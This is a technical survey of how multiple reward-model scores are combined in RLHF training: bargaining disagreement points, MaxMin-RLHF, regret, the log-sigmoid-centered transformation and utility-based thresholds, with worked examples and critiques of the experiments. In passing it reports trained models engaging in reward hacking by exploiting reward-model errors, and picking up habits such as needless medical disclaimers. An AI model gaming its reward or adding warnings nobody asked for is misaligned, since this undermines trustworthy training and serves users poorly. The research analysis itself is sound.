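Adding a constant to all the helpfulness scores raises d_h by the same constant, so the gain stays the same. Rescaling the scores doesn't change which product is largest, so the choice depends on neither the zeros nor the scales. This doesn't contradict the result about the isoelastic family, because that result concerns rules that use only the utilities of the options, while the bargaining solution has an extra input for each party. The offset cancels only if d_h is the score that the same reward model gives to some response to the same prompt, because a fixed number entered by an engineer won't change when the scores do.

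In a wage negotiation, the disagreement point is what happens if the two sides fail to agree, such as the worker taking another job offer. There is no such outcome when combining helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so the developer has to choose the disagreement point. Three candidates are the average score of the starting model's responses, the score of a refusal, and the worst score available on each objective.

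To compare them, take responses P (4, 1) and Q (2, 2.5) from the earlier example and add a compromise, M, that scores 3 for helpfulness and 1.8 for safety. Suppose a refusal scores (−2, 2), a dangerous response D scores (3, −4), and the starting model's responses average (1, 0).

| Disagreement point | Product for P | Product for M | Product for Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model's average (1, 0) | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 | 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 | M |
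| Refusal (−2, 2) | Excluded: less safe than refusing | Excluded: less safe than refusing | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | Q |
| Worst score on each objective (−2, −4) | 6 × 5 = 30 | 5 × 5.8 = 29 | 4 × 6.5 = 26 | P |

Each disagreement point leads to a different response. Raising the reference value for an objective shrinks all the gains on that objective, so the differences between them become proportionally larger and count for more in the product. Similarly, a worker with a good outside offer gets better terms in wage negotiations. If the starting model's average safety score were 1.2 instead of 0, P would be excluded and Q would beat M by 1.3 to 1.2.

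The starting model's average scores are easy to estimate by sampling a few responses to each prompt and scoring them. Using them as the disagreement point also has a clear meaning, since it requires training to improve every objective. But the compromise then depends on what the starting model happens to be good at. Applying the product to the model's average scores also causes a technical problem, because training starts at the disagreement point, where every gain is zero. A small improvement in one objective leaves the product at zero, and taking the logarithm doesn't help because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

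A refusal makes most sense as the reference point for requests that a model would otherwise decline. But if the refusal is the safest response available, no answer improves on its safety, and the rule always refuses. For a harmless question, a good answer and a refusal should be about equally safe, so the safety gains are close to zero and small errors in the reward model determine which answers qualify.

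Using the worst scores as reference values means that no gain is negative. This choice resembles an assumption that Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) call fundamental in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*: one alternative, the "origin", is among the worst states for every individual. With reward models for different objectives, there may be no response that every model scores lowest. In the example, the refusal is worst on helpfulness and D is worst on safety, so no response scores (−2, −4).

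The worst scores also depend on which bad responses are among the candidates. Without D, the lowest safety score would be P's score of 1, so P's product would fall to 0 and Q would win with 4 × 1.5 = 6 against 5 × 0.8 = 4 for M. Adding D, a dangerous response that nobody would choose, therefore switches the choice from Q to P, the least safe of the other three. The sample size also affects the compromise, because larger samples tend to include worse responses.

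A negative gain means that a response is worse than the disagreement point on that objective. Bargaining theory excludes such responses, which is necessary because two losses would otherwise multiply to a positive number. If every response has a loss on at least one objective, the result is the disagreement outcome. Exclusion works well for choosing from a list but badly as a training signal. A response that falls below the safety reference by 0.1 and one that falls below it by 10 are both excluded, so a language model that produces only such responses gets no indication of how to improve.

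### One constant for every group

Zhong and colleagues use the simpler Nash rule, without a disagreement point, in a theory of training one language model for several groups, which they call parties. Each party supplies its own comparisons. The score of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant:

R_m(x, y) = θ_m · φ(x, y) + C₀

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers that describes the prompt and response, such as a pretrained model's internal representation of them, and θ_m contains party m's weights. The constant C₀ is the same for all parties and exceeds the largest possible absolute value of the weighted sum, so all the scores are positive. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that C₀ cancels from every comparison, that different values of C₀ may lead to different best policies, and that their guarantees hold only for the value chosen.

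The running example shows the effect of C₀. Adding a constant c to all four scores of P and Q gives products of (4 + c)(1 + c) for P and (2 + c)(2.5 + c) for Q. Q has the larger product when c is below 2, and P does when c is above 2. P also has the larger sum. A large constant tends to make the two rules agree because ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of logarithms, and the logarithm of C₀ + v is almost linear in v when C₀ is much larger than v. Requiring a constant large enough to make every conceivable score positive therefore pushes the Nash rule towards the utilitarian one and removes some of the protection for badly off parties that is the reason for using the Nash rule.

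Sharing one constant doesn't make the parties' zeros comparable either. The comparisons depend only on differences between features, so shifting all the features by the same vector leaves the fit unchanged. But it changes each party's scores by a different amount, because the parties have different weights. In the example with alternatives A, B and C, suppose the only feature has values 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the two parties' weights are 1 and −1. Setting C₀ to 0.5 produces the original scores, and both the Nash and the egalitarian rule choose B. If the feature values are shifted to 1, 0.5 and 0, C₀ has to rise to 1 to keep the scores from becoming negative. The scores are then (2, 0) for A, (1.5, 0.5) for B and (1, 1) for C, and both rules choose C. (Strictly, C₀ has to be slightly larger in both cases, but this changes neither choice.) The parties' preferences are the same, but the outcome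 changed because the origin of the representation moved, and in a pretrained model the position of that origin is an accident of training.

More data would not fix this, because it reduces the error in the weights θ_m and does not affect the constant C₀. Zhong and colleagues prove that the welfare lost through estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under all three rules, where n is the number of comparisons per party. In a simulation with 24 parties, their method came closer to the best achievable Nash welfare than methods that pooled the parties' comparisons, which still fell substantially short as the data grew. This supports keeping the parties separate, but it is little evidence about where to set the zero, since the simulation used the rewards' given normalization to evaluate the results.

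Their theory applies the welfare rule to each party's average score over all prompts, while the earlier examples combined the scores of individual responses. Fan and colleagues show that this can make a large difference. A policy that gives two users scores of (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) otherwise has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which looks fair, although one user gets nothing each time. They therefore calculate the welfare of each outcome and maximize the average. The offset for every prompt matters if a developer combines the scores of individual responses, but only each party's average offset matters if the developer averages first.

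### Training for the worst-off group

That single number can determine the result of egalitarian training. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed *MaxMin-RLHF* to protect minorities whose preferences a single reward model overlooks. They trained one reward model on two groups of users with opposite preferences, one group ten times the size of the other. The model predicted the majority's choices with 71.6% accuracy and the minority's with 42%, which is worse than guessing.

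The method groups users by assigning each one to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retraining each reward model on its assigned users, and repeating. It then trains the language model by repeating two steps. It computes each group's average reward under the current language model to find the group with the lowest, then updates the language model to increase that group's reward, subject to a KL penalty.

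Offsets affect which group the algorithm picks as worst off, but not the update itself, which uses only that group's reward model. The paper doesn't describe centering or rescaling the groups' scores before the algorithm compares them, although the software may do so. If two groups have average scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the second counts as worst off. If training had produced a reward model for the second group with scores 1 point higher, that group would average 1.4, and the first would count as worst off.

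An offset in one group's reward model can shift the compromise a long way over a whole training run. Suppose group A wants concise answers, group B wants detailed ones, and t is the share of concise answers. A's average score is 4t and B's is 4(1 − t). Ignoring the KL penalty, maximizing the lower of the two averages gives t = 0.5, where they are equal. If B's reward model adds 2 to every score, the averages are equal at t = 0.75. If it adds 4 or more, B's average is never below A's, so training ends with only concise answers, and a method designed to protect minorities ignores group B completely.

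Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 replaced human annotators, following written descriptions of what each group wanted. The tests covered three pairs of groups, with 30 training users in each group. For the evaluation, GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B from each group's point of view. The table gives the win rates in percent, with the first group's result first. The comparison models were trained on a single reward model for both groups.

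| What the two groups want | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, equal groups | Single reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for a schoolchild / for a PhD student | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / very informative answers | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly answers | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The minority does 10 to 15 points better with MaxMin-RLHF than with the 10:1 reward model. However, MaxMin-RLHF learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the column for equal groups is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF also does better there in all six cases, but by only 0.8 to 8 points, and with 50 prompts a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment also replaces one reward model with two and introduces the minimum at the same time. Training on the sum of the two reward models would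 have shown how much the minimum itself contributes.

Under MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups' win rates differ by at most 2.5 points, which gives no sign that an offset let one group dominate the training. This is weak evidence, because both groups may also have rewarded general improvements in quality. A direct test would add a constant to one group's scores, repeat the training and measure how far the win rates move.

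### Minimizing the largest regret

Chakraborty and colleagues also define a quantity that avoids this problem, though they use it for a theorem about single reward models and not in the training algorithm. A group's alignment gap is the best value that a language model trained only for that group could attain, minus the value that the actual model attains. Both values are measured with the group's own reward model and include the KL penalty. Decision theorists would call this gap the group's regret. Both values contain the group's offset, so it cancels. A developer could train the language model to minimize the largest regret, which amounts to using each group's best attainable score as its zero.

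In the example with concise and detailed answers, both groups can attain a score of 4 before any offset. Their regrets are 4 − 4t for A and 4t for B, and the larger regret is smallest at t = 0.5, whatever the offsets are. The scale still matters, but its effect is reversed. With B's scores doubled, maximizing the minimum raises the share of concise answers to two thirds, because B appears better off, while minimizing the largest regret lowers it to one third, because B appears to have more to lose. Dividing each group's regret by the difference between its best and worst attainable scores would remove the effect of scale, but would make the result depend on bad responses again.

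Estimating the best attainable score takes a lot of compute because each group needs a separate training run. Any error in the estimate also offsets that group's regret. If the run for group B ends half a point below the true optimum, the estimate of B's regret is half a point too low, and the compromise shifts towards A.

A more basic difficulty for objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness is that a very unsafe response can change which of the other responses is chosen. Among P, M and Q, the best scores are 4 for helpfulness and 2.5 for safety. The largest regrets are 1.5 for P, 1 for M and 2 for Q, so M is chosen. Now add a response with a helpfulness score of 7 and a safety score of −6. Its safety regret of 8.5 rules it out, but it raises the best helpfulness score to 7. The largest regrets become 3 for P, 4 for M and 5 for Q, so the choice moves to P, the least safe of the three.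 If a user asks how to make a weapon, the most helpful response is likely to be the one that complies fully, and every safe response then counts as a large loss of helpfulness. To avoid this, a developer has to decide which responses are acceptable before calculating the regrets.

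## A reference value as the standard for a good response

A developer can also first decide which responses are acceptable, then derive the combined score from that decision. *Reward Model Aggregation*, a 2023 workshop paper by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, takes this approach and combines reward models with logical operations. In the conference paper that followed, Wang and colleagues call a response good if a labeler would prefer it to a chosen reference response. They show that this definition leads to the formula log σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's score and r_ref is the reference response's score. They call this the log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) transformation.

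### From a definition to a formula

Let G be the event that a labeler judges response y to prompt x to be good. The goal is a language model that writes what the starting model would write if someone threw away its bad responses. Bayes' rule gives the distribution:

p(y | x, G) ∝ π₀(y | x) · p(G | x, y)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs dividing by its sum over all responses. One could draw from this distribution by hand: sample a response from the starting model, ask a randomly chosen labeler whether it is good, and start again if the answer is no. Wang and colleagues add an exponent that controls how strict the selection is:

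target(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · p(G | x, y)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1/3, for instance, a response would have to satisfy three independent labelers in a row.

KL-penalized training on a reward u has an optimum proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/γ). This matches the target if exp(u/γ) equals p(G | x, y)^(1/γ), which holds when u = log p(G | x, y), the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

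A pointwise reward model supplies this probability directly as σ(r). It is tempting to do the same with a model trained on comparisons, but Wang and colleagues give two reasons why that would be wrong: only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are log odds, and the free offset would change the result. Defining "good" as "preferred to the reference response" solves both problems, because the Bradley–Terry model then gives p(G | x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)). The reward becomes

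u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

This is the paper's first theorem. The prompt's offset cancels, as it did from gains over a disagreement point.

In an earlier example, the starting model gave response A 90% of the time and response B 10%, and B scored two points higher. Training on the raw scores with γ = 1 raised B's share to 45%. If A is the reference response, A's probability of being good is 50% and B's is 88%, so B's share rises only to 16%. B's probability of being good cannot exceed 100%, which is twice A's, so training can at most double B's frequency relative to A, however high B scores.

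Wang and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores multiplies the second response's frequency relative to the first by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. If the reference is a good response, a person would see little difference between the two, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell them apart.

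### Good on every objective

With several objectives, each reward model gets its own reference response, and the goal is a response that is good on all of them. The reward should then be the logarithm of the probability that a response passes every test at once. Separate reward models can't supply this, because each one gives only the probability of passing its own test. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgment on one objective is independent of the judgments on the others. The probabilities then multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

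u(x, y) = Σ log σ( rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ_ref(x) )

This is the second theorem. Ranking responses by this sum is the same as ranking them by the product of their win probabilities. Because probabilities are never negative, two bad scores can't multiply into a good one, as two negative raw scores can.

The paper compares two responses. Response y₁ beats the reference for each of two objectives with probability 0.9. Response y₀ beats the first reference with probability 0.45 and the second with probability 0.99. In log odds, the units of Bradley–Terry scores, y₁ is 2.2 above each reference, while y₀ is 0.2 below the first and 4.6 above the second. Both totals are 4.4, so training on the plain sum favors neither response. The probability of being good on both objectives is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for y₁ and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for y₀. With γ = 1, training on the transformed sum therefore favors y₁ by about 1.8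 to 1.

The result depends on where the references are. The first row of the table gives Wang and colleagues' example. The other rows, which are not from their paper, show the probabilities recalculated for different references.

| Change to the references | y₁ good on both | y₀ good on both | Ratio of y₁ to y₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.446 | 1.8 |
| First lowered by 3 | 0.895 | 0.933 | 0.96 |
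| First lowered by 10 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.91 |
| First raised by 3 | 0.278 | 0.039 | 7.2 |
| Both raised by 10 | 0.000000167 | 0.000000166 | 1.004 |

Lowering the first reference by 3 points makes y₀ the better response, and the switch happens once the reference has fallen by 2.4 points. After the full 3-point reduction, y₀ beats that reference 94% of the time, so its weakness on the first objective almost disappears and its lead on the second determines which response ranks higher. The plain sums would still tie in every row.

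### Why the reference acts as a weight

The reference value matters here because it determines where on the log-sigmoid curve a response falls. The slope of the curve shows how much the transformed score rises when the original score rises by a small amount:

slope = σ( r_ref − r )

The slope is about 0.12 for a response 2 points above the reference, 0.5 for one at the reference, and about 0.88 for one 2 points below. The slope is also the probability that a labeler would prefer the reference response, so an objective gets more weight when the response is more likely to fail on it. If a response is 2 points above the helpfulness reference and 2 points below the safety reference, a small gain in safety counts 7.4 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness.

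Wang and colleagues write that a lower reference for one objective makes that reward saturate more easily, so training concentrates on the other objective. They use the references in place of explicit weights. Unlike a weight in a plain sum, which is the same for every response, the effective weight here changes as the response improves.

If the reference is far above all the responses, the transformation is almost linear. When t is a large negative number, σ(t) is almost equal to e^t, so log σ(t) is almost equal to t. The transformed score is then almost the original score minus a constant, and if this holds for every objective, the method reduces to the plain sum with equal weights. In the last row of the table, where both references are 10 points higher, the two responses are nearly tied again. An objective has almost no effect when its reference is far below all the responses, because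 every response is almost certain to beat the reference and log σ is close to zero for all of them. In the example with A and B, a reference 5 points above A gives B a share of 44%, almost the same as with raw scores. With a reference 5 points below A, B's share stays at 10%, the same as before training.

Wang and colleagues recommend setting the reference value to the score of a good response that the language model could plausibly produce, in a range where the reward model's predictions are meaningful. For harmlessness, they suggest the score of a canned refusal. A refusal would score far too low to be the reference for helpfulness, so there they estimate a high quantile of the starting model's scores.

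They also say that weighting the terms of the transformed sum has no clear motivation or interpretation, which seems too strong. Giving the safety term a weight of 2 squares the safety probability, as if two independent labelers had to approve the response's safety. The exponent 1/γ already raises the probabilities for all the objectives to a common power in the same way. A weight can also make one objective count more than another when a response falls far short on both. Changing the references can't do this, because the slope of each transformed reward never exceeds 1. Both slopes are already close to 1 for such a response, so the objectives count almost equally, and raising either reference further barely changes this.

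### Win probability as a common unit

After centering, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a labeler would prefer the response to a stated alternative. Responses P, M and Q from the earlier examples have helpfulness and safety scores of (4, 1), (3, 1.8) and (2, 2.5). The helpfulness reference is the starting model's average score of 1, and the safety reference is a refusal, which scores −2 for helpfulness and 2 for safety.

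| Response | More helpful than the starting model's average | Safer than refusing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 27% | 26% |
| M | 88% | 45% | 40% |
| Q | 73% | 62% | 46% |
| Refusal | 5% | 50% | 2% |

Q ranks first and the refusal last. The bargaining solution would have excluded P and M for being less safe than the refusal, whereas the transformation lowers their scores but keeps them in the comparison. It also distinguishes between responses that fall below a reference. A response 0.1 points below gets a transformed score of about −0.74, and one 10 points below gets −10, so the language model can learn that the first is better even if it never produces anything above the reference.

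With the three earlier disagreement points as references, the transformed sum gives the same choices as the product of gains: M for the starting model's average, Q for the refusal, and P for the worst score on each objective. The new method changes how the rule treats failures, but the reference still determines the compromise.

Other aggregation rules can also use win probabilities. Taking the minimum, for example, compares P's 27% chance of being safer than a refusal with Q's 62% chance, and no offset can change either number. A 50% threshold on safety means "at least as safe as refusing" for any reward model. If a response only has to be good on at least one of two objectives, the probability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), again assuming independence. Under that rule, y₀ would beat y₁ in the paper's example, by 0.9945 to 0.99.

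Win probabilities, like raw Bradley–Terry scores, measure how much labelers agree, so the developer has to decide separately how serious a shortfall in safety is.

It also matters whether a reference value stands for one response or for many. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare each response with one or more reference responses and average the win probabilities. Averaging the reference scores first can give a different result. Suppose two reference responses score −4 and 4, and a new response scores 2. Against a single reference at their average, 0, the new response would have an 88% chance of winning. Against the two separately, it has chances of 99.8% and 12%, which average 56%. The gap is small if the reference responses have similar scores. Fu and colleagues found that one reference response was enough for good results in their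 experiments.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) uses a different quantity with a similar name. Its win-rate reward is the share of the starting model's responses to a prompt that score no higher than the response in question. The paper uses it to train models for several attempts at the same problem, but it would also put different objectives on a common scale from 0 to 1. Unlike the LSC transformation, it depends only on the order of the scores, so neither their offset nor their scale affects it. But it ignores how far apart the scores are. If the starting model's safety scores all lie within 0.2 points of one another, the safest response has a win rate of 100%, while the Bradley–Terry model would give it at most a 55% chance against any of the others. Adding win rates across several objectives could therefore lead to a different choice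 from adding scores based on the Bradley–Terry model, because the win rate turns a trivial difference in safety into a large one.

Fu and colleagues also leave out the logarithm and use the win probability as the reward. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, and they want a bounded reward because very large values destabilize the critic, a network that predicts future rewards during training. But the probability curve flattens at both ends, so the worst responses provide little signal for improvement. At 4 points below the reference, the curve's slope is only 0.018, compared with 0.98 for the LSC transformation.

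With several objectives, leaving out the logarithm also changes the goal. Adding win probabilities gives the expected number of objectives on which a labeler prefers the response to the reference. Under that sum, a response with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 ties with one that has 0.5 and 0.5, although the first has a probability of about 0.01 of being good on both objectives and the second has 0.25. Fu and colleagues use one reward at a time, so they don't face this problem.

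A small pilot in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compared four rewards based on a teacher model's yes-or-no judgment of each response: the log odds, the probability, the log probability, and the bare verdict. The log probability produced the largest gains in accuracy, 21.0 percentage points on mathematical word problems and 5.7 on coding problems, and the verdict produced the smallest average gain. This is consistent with the case for the logarithm, but the pilot used only one random seed. It also had a single objective, so it did not test combining rewards.

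### How far the assumptions can fail

The derivation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds for comparisons with the reference response, but the training data may contain few of these. The model predicts the missing comparisons by adding log odds from other comparisons. For example, if a response beats an intermediate response 88% of the time, and the intermediate response beats the reference 88% of the time, the model predicts that the first response will beat the reference 98% of the time.

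That prediction can fail when labelers differ. Suppose half the labelers don't care about an objective and choose at random, while the other half pick the better response 99% of the time at each step. The average win rate at each step is 74.5%, from which the Bradley–Terry model predicts 90% over two steps. The true figure is 75%, because the labelers who don't care still choose at random. The objective would therefore get a slope of 0.10, as if only a tenth of the labelers would still choose the reference, when in fact a quarter would. Asking labelers to compare some responses directly with the reference would reveal the error.

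Independence requires only that the two judgments of a given response don't influence each other, so helpful responses can still be less harmless in general. The judgments might be related anyway, for example because some labelers are lenient about everything. If the separate probabilities are p and q, the probability of passing both tests must lie between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two. This range is 0.80 to 0.90 for y₁ and 0.44 to 0.45 for y₀, so no dependence between the judgments could reverse the result of the paper's example. If the first reference falls by 3 points, y₀ becomes more likely to pass both tests whatever the dependence, so the reference matters more here than the independence assumption.

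Dependence between the tests can more easily reverse closer choices. In the table of win probabilities, M's chance of passing both tests could be as high as 45% and Q's as low as 35%, which would put M ahead. The independence assumption fails completely when several reward models measure the same thing. If five models of one objective each give a response an 80% chance of being good, multiplying gives 33%, but if all five are predicting the same judgment, the correct probability is 80%. Adding their transformed scores has the same effect on training as making the KL penalty five times weaker. Objectives that overlap, such as harmlessness and politeness, would cause milder double counting.

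The scores also have to be in the right units. After centering, a response that scores the same as the reference gets a probability of σ(0), or 50%, on any scale, but every other probability depends on the scale. With the starting model's average of (1, 0) as the reference for both objectives, P, M and Q have probabilities of 70%, 76% and 68% of being good on both, so M ranks highest. If the safety model's score differences were all three times too large, the probabilities would be 91%, 88% and 73%, and P, the least safe of the three, would rank highest.

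In a plain sum, tripling the safety scores had the opposite effect and favored Q, the safest. Here all three responses are safer than the reference, and exaggerating their lead makes all three look safe enough, so the choice depends on helpfulness. If they were all less safe than the reference, exaggerating the gap would make safety count for more. A developer who knows only that a reward model's scores are too large therefore can't predict which objective will benefit.

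Dividing scores by their standard deviation, a common way to put reward models on the same scale, can introduce the same error into a model that was correct. If the standard deviation is 2, a response 2 points above the reference ends up only 1 point above, and its apparent win probability drops from 88% to 73%.

Held-out comparisons can show whether the units are right. If labelers choose the favored response only 75% of the time when the model predicts 90%, the predicted log odds are twice as large as they should be, and halving the scores corrects them at that point. The correction may not last through training. Fu and colleagues found that predicted win probabilities agreed well with the win rates of a judging model until reward hacking began, when the language model starts to exploit errors in the reward model. From then on, a high win probability may only mean that the language model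 has found such an error. Because the LSC transformation has a small slope above the reference, it limits the incentive to exploit errors there, but it doesn't make the probabilities correct.

### A threshold from utility theory

Economics offers another reason to treat gains above some level as less valuable. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Inada conditions, which describe how the benefit of a good such as bread depends on how much someone has. More bread is always better, but each extra piece adds less than the one before. The benefit of another piece approaches zero as the amount of bread grows without limit, and becomes infinite as the amount falls to zero.

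A standard function with these properties is constant relative risk aversion, which uses the same powers and logarithm as the isoelastic family of welfare rules. Like that family, it assumes that zero already has a meaning. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore add a threshold, τ, for the lowest satisfactory score. With b for the penalty factor and ρ for the curvature, their transformation is

b · (r − τ) if r ≤ τ

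( (r − τ + 1)^(1 − ρ) − 1 ) / (1 − ρ) if r > τ

At ρ = 1 the second line becomes log(r − τ + 1). They set b = 2, ρ = 1 and τ = 0, so a score below zero counts double and a positive score r becomes log(1 + r). The slope is 2 everywhere below the threshold, drops to 1 just above it, and falls to 0.33 at 2 points above and 0.1 at 9 points above. The LSC slopes at 2 and 9 points above are 0.12 and about 0.0001. The utility-based curve therefore penalizes scores below the threshold more heavily than LSC does, and it still gives some reward for improvement well above the threshold.

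The threshold serves the same purpose as the reference value, but it isn't the score of a response. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose it by trying several values on validation data, and used the same number for every prompt. Their reward models learned from comparisons, so the scores have a free offset for each prompt, which makes a fixed threshold unreliable. Wang and colleagues object to any constant reference for this reason.

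In the main experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness score and added the unchanged helpfulness score. They trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open language model, on this combined score. A prompted language model then compared its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. With ties counted as half a win, the model trained with the transformed score won 61% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The plain-sum model had learned undesirable behaviors, such as attaching a medical disclaimer to a remark about food and culture.

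The paper's appendix also gives results for other thresholds. The table shows the same preference rates on the test set for two sets of curves. With b = 1 and ρ = 0, the transformation only subtracts τ from every harmlessness score.

| Threshold τ | Subtraction only: harmlessness / helpfulness | b = 2, ρ = 1: harmlessness / helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 55% / 51% | 57% / 55% |
| −1 | 49% / 63% | 50% / 62% |
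| 0 | 50% / 50% | 61% / 52% |
| 5 | 55% / 52% | 54% / 17% |

Subtracting a constant from one term of a sum doesn't change the optimum, so every result in the middle column should be close to 50%. Yet one of these models reached 63% for helpfulness, a difference far too large to be explained by the reported standard errors of about 1 point. Either the constant disturbed the training process, or results vary this much between identical training runs. Maura-Rivero and colleagues can't tell which, because they have only one result for each setting. The 52% for helpfulness in the main experiment is well within this variation, and the 61% for harmlessness is only 6 points above the best result from subtraction alone.

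The drop to 17% at a threshold of 5 is too large to explain this way. It is also in the expected direction, because a higher threshold puts more responses in the range where harmlessness counts double. But when Maura-Rivero and colleagues raised the penalty factor to 3 and kept the threshold at 5, the model scored 57% for helpfulness and 37% for harmlessness, the reverse of what a heavier penalty on harmful responses should produce.

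## Experiments that test the reference value in helpfulness and harmlessness training

In theory, moving a reference value should change the result when developers add log-sigmoid scores, but not when they add raw scores. Few experiments test this with more than one reward model. Wang and colleagues ran the fullest set in their 2024 paper introducing the LSC transformation, log σ(r − r_ref). They trained small language models to be helpful, harmless or both, once with raw scores and once with transformed ones.

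### Models, data and training

The data came from Anthropic. Each item contains the start of a conversation with an assistant, two candidate replies and a label showing which one a human preferred. There are about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Wang and colleagues used half of each set to train a reward model and the other half to train the language model. Both reward models were versions of T5-base, a network with 220 million parameters. The language model was PaLM-2-XXS, a small member of Google's PaLM 2 family. The researchers first fine-tuned it on the preferred replies from the helpfulness data.

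They then trained this starting model for 20,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, repeating the training with different KL penalties. They compared models at equal KL divergence from the starting model. This is fairer than comparing them at equal penalties because the transformed reward flattens out once a response passes the reference, so a given penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point. When training on two objectives, they used penalties of about 0.014 to 0.11 for the transformed rewards and 0.07 to 0.19 for the best weighted sum, so that both covered a similar range of divergences.

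The experiments with two objectives also included best-of-k sampling, with k up to 191. Best-of-k doesn't train the language model, so any difference in the results comes from the combined score itself. It also stays closer to the starting model. By the bound from Beirami and colleagues, the divergence at k = 191 is at most 4.3, whereas the training runs reached 14 and more. With a single reward model, best-of-k couldn't have tested the transformation, because the log-sigmoid preserves the order of the scores.

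### How the references were set

The references differed between the experiments:

| Experiment | Helpfulness reference | Harmlessness reference |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one objective | 85th percentile of the starting model's scores | Variants of "I can't answer that" |
| Best-of-k, both objectives | Median of the starting model's scores | Median of the starting model's scores |
| PPO, both objectives | 75th percentile of the starting model's scores | Apparently still the median |

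A refusal is easy to score for any prompt, but a percentile requires many samples. Wang and colleagues therefore trained two predictors. They drew 64 responses per prompt from the starting model, scored them, and calculated the mean and standard deviation. One predictor learned to estimate the mean from the prompt alone and the other learned to estimate the standard deviation. The reference for a new prompt is

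r_ref(x) = predicted mean + s · predicted standard deviation

If the scores follow a normal distribution, s = 0 puts the reference at the median, s = 0.7 at roughly the 75th percentile and s = 1.04 at the 85th. The predicted mean includes the prompt's offset, so subtracting the reference removes the offset to the extent that the prediction is accurate. Any error in the predicted mean shifts the reference by the same amount.

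The bell curve may fit harmlessness scores badly. If the starting model refuses a request half the time and complies the other half, the scores form two clusters, and the estimated median falls in the gap between them. Most responses to that prompt would then score far above or far below the reference.

The choice of percentile can change which response ranks highest. The earlier responses P, M and Q have helpfulness and safety scores of (4, 1), (3, 1.8) and (2, 2.5). Suppose the starting model's scores average (1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 for helpfulness. With the median as the reference for both objectives, M has a 76% chance of being good on both and P has a 70% chance. Raising the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile lowers these to 67% for M and 66% for P. At the 85th percentile, P ranks higher, with 64% to M's 62%.

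Wang and colleagues chose the references for the two-objective experiments based on the best weights for the ordinary sum of raw scores, without searching for the best references directly. In best-of-k, equal weights worked best, so they used the median for both objectives. In PPO, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness worked best, so they raised the helpfulness reference. They chose lower percentiles than in the single-objective runs because a model that must satisfy two objectives is less likely to saturate either. They describe these choices as "likely not optimal" and report no two-objective results for other references. They also did not use the canned refusal in these experiments, although it is the clearest example of a reference with a meaning of its own.

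### Results with one and two objectives

For single objectives, two judges evaluated the trained models. One was T5-XXL, a much larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. A response won if its T5-XXL score exceeded the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses on helpfulness, or the 95th on harmlessness. The other judge was a larger PaLM 2 model, which chose between responses from the trained and starting models. To reduce the effect of presentation order, Wang and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority.

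The transformed reward did better than the raw reward under both judges at every level of KL divergence. The paper plots the win rates as curves but gives no figures for them in the text. The models trained on transformed rewards also produced fewer very low-scoring and very high-scoring responses. They relied less on formatting answers as lists and on telling users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, two habits that the reward models scored highly.

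With two objectives, the transformed sum beat the best of several weighted sums in both best-of-k and PPO. Models that stay close to the starting model have little opportunity for reward hacking, so Wang and colleagues attribute the gains in best-of-k and at low KL divergence to the fact that the transformed sum rewards responses that are good on both objectives. The distribution of scores supports this. With the transformed sum, a response's two centered scores were often similar, whereas the weighted sum more often produced a high score on one objective and a much lower score on the other.

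At high KL divergence, the gap widened. The weighted sum pushed the language model towards extreme harmlessness scores even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. The model kept its helpfulness scores up by exploiting errors in the helpfulness reward model more than it did when trained on helpfulness alone. The log-sigmoid removes most of the incentive for extreme scores on either objective. The gains therefore come from both a better trade-off and less reward hacking, and experiments with PPO alone can't separate the two effects.

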